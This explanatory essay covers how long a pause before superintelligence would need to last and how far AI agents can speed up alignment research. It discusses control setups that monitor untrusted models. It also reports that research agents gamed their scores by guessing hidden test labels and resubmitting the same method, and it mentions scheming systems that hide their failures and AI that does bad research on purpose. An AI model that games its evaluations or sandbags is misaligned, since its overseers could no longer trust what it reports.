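In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used the time for alignment. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure or how much risk would remain. His claim is weaker than saying that a year or two would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

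Mainly because of timing, he thinks a slowdown makes more sense now than it did in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run the laboratories more reliably, improve alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

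Amodei also thinks there is little time left to start a slowdown. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, developers who waited a year before slowing down would spend their extra time working with systems that were already very dangerous.

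Anthropic's CEO wants developers to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Developers working at half speed, rather than stopping, would need two to four years to accumulate a year or two of delay.

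### More than three years after AI can replace researchers

A longer answer, from online discussions among AI safety researchers, is more than three years, counted from a later starting point. The period would begin once developers had built AI systems that can replace top human experts and that people can trust at least as much as a well-regarded person, even on questions where nobody checks the answer. During that time, competition would not force developers to build anything substantially more capable.

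The reasoning is that much of the danger comes from vastly superhuman systems, while systems near the human level are easier to make safe. Once people had near-human-level systems they could trust, those systems could do far more than research on aligning superintelligence. For example, they could recommend a longer delay or work on a completely different kind of AI. They could also think much faster than people, so three calendar years might be enough for research in which each step depends on the one before.

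The three years exclude the time developers need to make the first systems trustworthy. If that took the one or two extra years Amodei has in mind, the total would be more than four or five years. The proposal also doesn't depend on any developer having a lead this long. Under the proposal, AI labor would help secure the time, for instance by improving satellite tracking of data centers and the methods countries use to verify agreements.

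### Ten years in *AI 2040*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives ten years late, but developers spend about half of that time building more capable systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies train better models in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at about the level of the best human minds. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Scott Alexander allows about ten years for the alignment research done during the pause, but these dates leave only about five.

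The pause begins with AI systems that nobody fully trusts. People keep them in data centers where copying a model out over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers use the untrusted systems to develop better ways of checking AI. They put billions of copies to work on alignment only once they can trust some systems to do that research honestly.

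Kokotajlo thinks a safe slowdown would need to last years, as he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A scheming system would hide its failures, so fixing the visible ones is not enough. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures will also slow the remaining work. If developers stopped four times for six months each, and safety measures lengthened five years of development by a fifth, superintelligence would arrive three years later than it otherwise would.

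Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. His ten-year figure therefore depends on getting trustworthy AI researchers early enough, much as the three-year proposal does.

The authors would extend the pause if alignment were still unsolved in 2040. Astral Codex Ten goes further and says people should wait until 2100 if the trusted AI systems said they needed that long to be sure about superintelligence. The main reasons not to wait that long are the risks of war and cheating, and aligned AI would be guarding against both by then.

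### Why MIRI thinks no fixed period is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares reject the idea that aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) takes a certain number of years. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on their book's website, they argue that the main difficulty is that mistakes are lethal. They think humanity would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that researchers would very likely agree on a wrong answer if they had three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

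Scientists often settle on a false theory and correct it when the evidence becomes overwhelming. The page gives the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for many centuries that the sun went around the earth and gave up this view only after Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter and saw moons that did not circle the earth. In alignment, the overwhelming evidence would be a superintelligence that kills everyone, so nobody would be left to correct the theory.

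This argument depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If those systems fail in the same ways a superintelligence would, but harmlessly, researchers can try again after a failure. Amodei's proposal assumes that current models already provide a lot of this evidence. Kokotajlo partly concedes MIRI's point by worrying about hidden failures, but he expects that researchers with enough time can uncover them in human-level systems. MIRI would reply that a theory can pass every test on human-level systems and still fail on smarter ones. No experiment can settle this safely in advance, which may explain why the two camps have changed their positions so little.

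Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty banning advanced AI indefinitely. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

### Bostrom's formula for the best delay

Bostrom counts the deaths that occur during a delay as a harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient may do better by waiting for a more skillful surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

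He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, so about 2.5 percent die each year. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives people a longer expected lifespan as long as the risk that everyone dies is below 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence.

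People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose the initial risk is p₀ and each year of safety work removes a fraction g of whatever risk remains. With m₀ as the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ as the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Otherwise, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, this threshold is about 19 percent. At that point, another year of work would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but during that year about 2 percent of people would die who would otherwise have survived to benefit, so waiting longer has no net benefit.

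The table combines these thresholds with some of the delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
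| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delay is short when safety progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and usually short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is long when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate or slow. Two people who agree that the risk is 50 percent can therefore disagree about whether to wait nine years or not at all, only because they expect alignment research to move at different speeds.

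The results also depend on the assumed benefits. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best delay with 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress would grow from eight months to almost eleven years. Bostrom also tries discounting, which counts later years of life for less. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best delay in the same case grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

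### Why he favors a short pause near the end

In a more detailed version, Bostrom lets the speed of safety research change over time. Once researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people) to study and help them, he expects a burst of progress, which he calls a safety windfall, followed by diminishing returns as they run out of easy problems.

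In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Safety work then proceeds at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The next table applies these rates to a system that would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched immediately.

| Length of pause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
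| 2 months | 41% |
| 3.6 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 33% |
| 1.3 years | 26% |
| 6.3 years | 20% |

On this schedule, six months remove 17 percentage points of risk, and almost six more years remove another 13. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In scenarios where AGI would otherwise take five more years, the best plan under this calculation is often to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause, so researchers can begin the productive phase sooner.

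These pause lengths are less reliable than their precision suggests. They end exactly when the assumed phases end, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, so they mostly reflect the guess about when progress will slow. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raises the rate in the third phase from 5 to 10 percent a year, the best pause for a 50 percent risk grows from 1.3 to 4.1 years. Nobody has measured any of these rates. The idea that safety research moves fastest soon after a capable system appears is more plausible than any particular schedule.

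A developer might also do better by letting test results decide when the pause ends. Bostrom adds simple safety tests that can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible. In the scenario above, if the developer doesn't initially know how dangerous its system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to just over five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. With faster progress in the third phase, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases people are better off on average, provided whoever controls the launch acts on the results.

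### People alive now and future generations

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and most of his case for short delays depends on this. Each year of waiting means another year of deaths among them. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of it a year, someone with ten years left to live should want superintelligence launched after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

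*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates the best pause if nearly everyone stops dying of age and disease once AGI is available but before it is launched. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years for a 50 percent risk, it becomes 6.3 years with a 3 percent discount rate and 14.9 years with a 1.5 percent rate. People would accept a much longer wait if they could expect to survive it.

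For someone who gives equal weight to future generations, ordinary deaths during a delay are still a loss, but they don't determine how long to wait, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity's future in the meantime. Suppose this chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year. The best time to launch is then when AI risk has fallen to just under 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this takes about 29 years, compared with eight months under Bostrom's formula.

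Diminishing returns make less difference on this view. With the four-phase schedule and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait would be about 78 years, because even slow safety progress removes more risk each year than the other dangers add. But if those dangers were ten times as large, at 1 percent a year, the best wait in the 29-year example would be only eight years. Concern for future generations therefore supports a long delay only if the other dangers stay fairly small during it.

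Bostrom left this perspective for later work, though he cites his own 2003 argument that even very long delays can be best for future generations if they lower the risk of extinction. He also warns that his results don't support any particular policy by themselves. They assume that someone can simply choose the launch date, which nobody can do.

### What limits a slowdown from above

All four limits that Astral Codex Ten discusses concern a slowdown under an international agreement, because no existing lead would last long enough to reach them.

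Agreements tend to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Given this record, a plan that needs 50 years of cooperation between the United States and China will probably fail. A failed deal could also leave the world worse off than before, since the race would resume with far more computing power.

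Cheating also limits how long a slowdown can last. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. A ten-year delay just fits within this limit, but a 30-year delay would not.

The estimate in *AI 2040* seems optimistic next to Carlsmith's arithmetic. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a project with 1.5 percent of a paused leader's computing power could match the leader in about four years. But the *AI 2040* estimate is for gaining a decisive advantage over the leader, which is harder than matching it. The project would also make algorithmic progress more slowly if it worked alone with few chips. This is one reason *AI 2040* relies mainly on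 additional chips for progress and tries to limit new algorithms, which could leak. Still, *AI 2040* treats its estimate as very uncertain, and a deal that leaked research to cheaters could have much less than a decade.

Inspection will eventually become unworkable because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a training run. If that requirement halves every eight months, a run that initially needs 100,000 chips would need about three after ten years. If it halves every 14 months, the slow end of the uncertainty range, the run would need about 260. Better chips would lower both numbers further. Inspectors can find a data center the size of a town, but they probably couldn't find one that fits in a university room. A slowdown could delay this point by restricting research on algorithms, but Alexander thinks that stopping that research entirely might require authoritarian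 measures.

During a slowdown, the world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. As alignment improves, each further year of delay removes less AI risk, while the yearly risk from everything else may stay the same or grow. At some point, another year would add as much risk as it removes. Alexander expects this to happen after decades, and he considers it a looser limit than the others.

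Bostrom adds that a temporary pause could become permanent, which matters to people who want superintelligence eventually. Each time the launch date arrives, people may delay again for a little more safety rather than accept the risk that day. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He also worries that a pause might come too early, achieve little, and leave people unwilling to pause later. Enforcing a long pause could require a surveillance system that would be hard to remove.

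### Beliefs that separate the camps

Much of the disagreement is about which stage of the work is hardest. Amodei describes what researchers can learn before models reach critical capability, while the three-year proposal mostly concerns what happens after AI can replace researchers. A person could accept both and want at least four years in total. MIRI rejects both because it doubts that evidence from weaker systems will apply to a superintelligence.

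The answers also depend on expectations about politics. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and wants the United States to keep its lead, so a year or two may partly reflect what he thinks developers could get. *AI 2040* assumes an unusually determined American government. Someone who thought a verified agreement could last ten years would have little reason to settle for two, unless they gave heavy weight to the deaths during the extra eight years, as Bostrom does.

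People with the same estimate of AI risk can hold any of these positions. Bostrom's calculation can support a pause of about a year at a 50 percent risk, which others would consider grounds for an indefinite ban. His reason is that everyone alive today would die within decades anyway if the present situation continued.

### Required time and available leads

The next table shows how much of each delay existing leads would cover if the follower didn't slow down. It uses the best company's typical three-month lead over its nearest rival and the American lead over China of four to eight months.

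| Required delay | Covered by a company's lead | Covered by the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 33–67% |
| 2 years | 13% | 17–33% |
| 3 years | 8% | 11–22% |
| 10 years | 3% | 3–7% |

Even the shortest estimate is longer than the United States' lead over China. If China kept its pace, a delay of one to two years would leave the United States four to 20 months behind, which Amodei wants to avoid. That is presumably why his plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

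Bostrom nevertheless prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its lead to a moratorium imposed by governments. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. He also thinks the competitor might agree to stop if the leader had found clear evidence of danger by then. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. If US companies stopped together, a six-month lead over China would cover the 3.6 months of fastest progress in his scenario, with more than two months to spare. A single company with a three-month lead would lose first place about two and a half weeks before those 3.6 months ended.

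## How much faster can AI systems make alignment research?

The leads and delays compared so far are in calendar months. If AI systems did most of the alignment work, a three-month lead could be long enough to do research that would take several years at today's pace. The speedup depends on how much of the work AI systems can do, how fast they do it, and how long the rest takes.

### From Superalignment to the present plans

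OpenAI made the idea its official plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, using 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work.

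To trust that first researcher, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge. It also had to search the resulting model for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings. It would then train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its checks caught them. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

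The team collapsed well before then, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, with much the same goal. He doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, but he hopes it can build a model that does alignment research as well as human experts and that those experts trust more than themselves. According to Transformer, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI improves itself. Human researchers are few, with about 600 people working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI by 2025, up from an estimated 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1.

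Nobody has built the general researcher that OpenAI described. The automated alignment researchers of 2026 are agents that propose and run experiments to raise a score, and people choose what the score measures.

### Ten failures with known benchmarks

In the largest of these experiments, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The models to be fixed were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

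For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score from a separate program. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, so they could build on one another's work.

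A method's score was the percentage of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives lower scores to methods with uneven results. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another scores 40 percent rather than 50, and a method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall. The rules also barred methods that clearly lowered the model's general ability, used benchmark data, or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

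The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and appeared in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations designed to bring out bad behavior.

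For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the 30 ideas they submitted, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic.

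This comparison favors the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general ability. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

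The experiment doesn't measure how much agents speed up research. The agents took 6.4 hours to outperform ideas that people had developed in at most eight, but the agents were running experiments during that time and the people weren't. To measure the speed-up, people would have to keep testing and revising until they matched the agents' best score. The difference in cost is much clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

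The agents mostly chose and refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents scored at least as well on the benchmarks. But in the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

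In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the situation of a leader that has stopped to align its newest system. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

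Chen and colleagues don't claim that the result applies to alignment as a whole, which would mean that a weaker model had done most of a company's alignment training in two and a half days. The early version had already received some training on alignment data, and the agent was optimizing for the same audit that supplied its final score. The audit covered only ten known failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

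The blog post about the experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), has a bolder title than the paper, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. That limit matters for a developer with a capability lead because the agents need a benchmark to work against, and the most dangerous failures may not have one yet.

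### Training a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describes an earlier Anthropic experiment with nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one, standing in for humans, can supervise it. Collin Burns and colleagues, including Aschenbrenner, had studied this problem at OpenAI.

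They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80 percent correctly if it trained on the right answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75 percent using only the weak teacher recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, for a score of 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work at a cost of about $18,000. As in the larger experiment, this isn't a clean comparison of speed, because the two people were adjusting known methods and stopped far below the agents' score.

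The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of problem, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's regular training system, performance improved by only half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. Anthropic says the experiment is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because most alignment problems have no single objective score.

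Giving these agents different starting points helped a great deal, even when the starting points were as vague as a suggestion to look at the model's internal states. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the humans had. In the experiment with ten failures, giving five agents different human ideas to start from made no difference. Those agents had all read a thorough survey of earlier work first, which may have given them enough ideas to choose from.

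Agents cheated in both experiments. Some agents working on weak supervision skipped the weak teacher and picked the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one guess at a time and watching the score. In the larger experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. In most of them, agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Checking for cheating takes up some of the time that automation saves.

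Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That could work for experiments that don't depend on one another. But in their setup, a training run took up to two hours, so 20 runs that each built on the one before could take 40 hours, no matter how many agents were available.

A third project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), introduced an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human help. It outperformed simpler automated methods and other models, but those comparisons don't show how much time it would save a human researcher.

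### Two open-ended questions

Other agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables of numbers no longer resembles its training data. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had outscored the 28 researchers, had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model, and additional GPU credits.

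The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote two complete papers. The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their credits for running the model. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were too weak, and many of those criticisms matched what the human experts later wrote. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research.

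Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The authors might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. Beforehand, twelve collaborators had given a median chance of 30 percent that a paper would be good enough to accept. Most who commented on the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic.

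The original researchers had spent months on their questions, so an acceptable paper from the agents after six days would have been strong evidence of a large speed-up. More time alone probably wouldn't have led the agents to succeed, since they didn't use the time they had. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a fixed score. The same is uncertain for alignment research, so it's hard to say how much of it today's agents could take over.

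### What the laboratories measure

The AI companies' own figures cover ordinary work as well as special experiments, but outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their value.

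In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The company also gives each new model code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A 52-fold speedup in this code doesn't mean that research went 52 times as fast.

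In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude model preferred the AI's suggestion 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the human had gone wrong, the test doesn't show that its models have better judgment than its staff.

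OpenAI has published less detail. In July 2026 it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this.

Company-wide gains are much smaller than gains on single tasks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's November estimate of a twofold speedup was too uncertain to settle the question. That same month, Anthropic warned in a revised filing for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Zvi reports in *AI #193*. A doubling may therefore be close or have just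 begun, but nobody has yet shown one that lasted.

These company-wide figures are for AI research in general. The speed-up for alignment research could be smaller, because alignment research often involves vaguer problems than capability research, as Anthropic notes.

### The bottleneck formula

AI can make some tasks dozens of times faster but speed up the whole project much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 50 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 1.8, but the other ten stay the same, so the project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster.

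In general, if a share p of the work goes k times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic used it to explain why human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The table shows how many months of ordinary alignment work would fit into a three-month lead.

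| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 8 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 25 months | 30 months |
| 99% | 14 months | 101 months | 300 months |

If AI makes 90 percent of the work 50 times faster, researchers could do a little over two years of work in three months. If it speeds up only 50 percent by the same factor, they could do only about six months of work in that time, and even infinitely fast AI would barely increase that. The claim that a short lead contains years of research therefore depends mostly on very little of the work staying slow.

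Better AI also adds less once the work it speeds up is already fast. If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work 50-fold, doubling that speedup to 100-fold would raise the total from 25 months to about 28. Halving the slow part instead, so that AI speeds up 95 percent of the work 50-fold, would raise the total to about 43 months.

Anthropic's figures are consistent under the formula if AI sped up two-thirds of the research. Making that share four times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall speed. This is only a rough check, since the fourfold figure comes from people's impressions of their own output.

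The formula also assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, but they do more of whatever AI makes easier. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have done that work without Claude, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the speed-up. But running more experiments can also save thinking time. If agents can try a thousand ideas in a week, a team may not need to spend a month choosing the best ten.

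### The parts that stay slow

AI may speed up some parts of alignment research more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that coding, reading and analysis take half the time, and AI makes them 50 times as fast. Waiting for experiments takes another fifth and choosing questions takes a tenth, and AI speeds up neither. Human review takes the remaining fifth, and AI makes it twice as fast. Research as a whole then goes about 2.4 times as fast, so a three-month lead is enough for a little over seven months of work at the old speed.

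Review takes longer when agents produce more. The experiment with ten failures produced 1,601 short papers. At half an hour each, one person would need 20 working weeks to read them, longer than a three-month lead. People can save most of that time by reading only the best papers. Wen and colleagues also spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them, but they expect agents' ideas to become harder to understand and check if training rewards only results.

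AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimated that an automated check of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. These were ordinary software bugs, and people would still have had to catch the other two-thirds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that both people and AI could miss systematic errors on alignment questions that people find hard to judge. Faster research might then only produce false confidence sooner.

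Experiments need computing power, and some take a long time to run. In the experiment with ten failures, half-hour training runs let five agents test about 150 methods in two days. If each run had taken two days, the same tests would have taken 60 days, most of a three-month lead. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work on a task for days, which could make alignment improve more slowly than capability. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so researchers can skip the rest.

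A leader that stops capability work can use the freed chips for alignment experiments. In the illustration above, if this halved the time spent waiting for experiments, the work done in three months would rise from seven months' worth to almost ten. Extra chips help most when researchers want to run many experiments at once, and less when one long experiment has to finish before the next can begin.

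Choosing the right question may be the hardest part of alignment research to speed up. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, November 2026) distinguishes running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what alignment should achieve and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of empirical research. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

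Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for poor judgment about which are promising. Its report on AI research says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great insights are rare. The results with Opus 4.8 support this for problems where researchers already had a good way to score results, since its agents did as well without a human's starting idea as with one. But when Kirgis and colleagues let the agents decide what would count as an answer, the same model ran hundreds of experiments and made little progress. A leader that doesn't yet know how to measure whether its system is scheming is closer to the second situation.

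Leaders can do some of the slow work before they stop. Suppose a tenth of the work isn't sped up and the rest goes 50 times as fast. Researchers could then do 25 months of ordinary work in three months, or 44 months if they had finished half of the slow part in advance. They can build and check benchmarks for known failures ahead of time, but they would have to use the lead itself to notice and measure failures that first appear in the leader's newest system.

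## Does automated alignment research make a short lead enough?

A developer with a short lead would aim for AI that can be trusted with the remaining alignment research, not for an aligned superintelligence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls such a system an alignment MVP (short for "minimum viable product"), a term he takes from Leike, if it does the research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align this weaker system, so aligning it can't be harder, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. People could also let the system continue its research while they reviewed the results and stepped in when they saw a problem, so they would not have to hand everything over to it.

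Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways. People may be unable to tell good research from bad, or the AI may do bad research on purpose. Even if the plan would work eventually, it may not work within a short lead. Some results may take a long time however many AI systems work on them, and a follower with similar AI would catch up sooner.

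### Judging research that has no score

Some research is easy to judge because a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text, goes up or down. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. They have a good record of doing this because further experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. People can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing, and they often continue to disagree.

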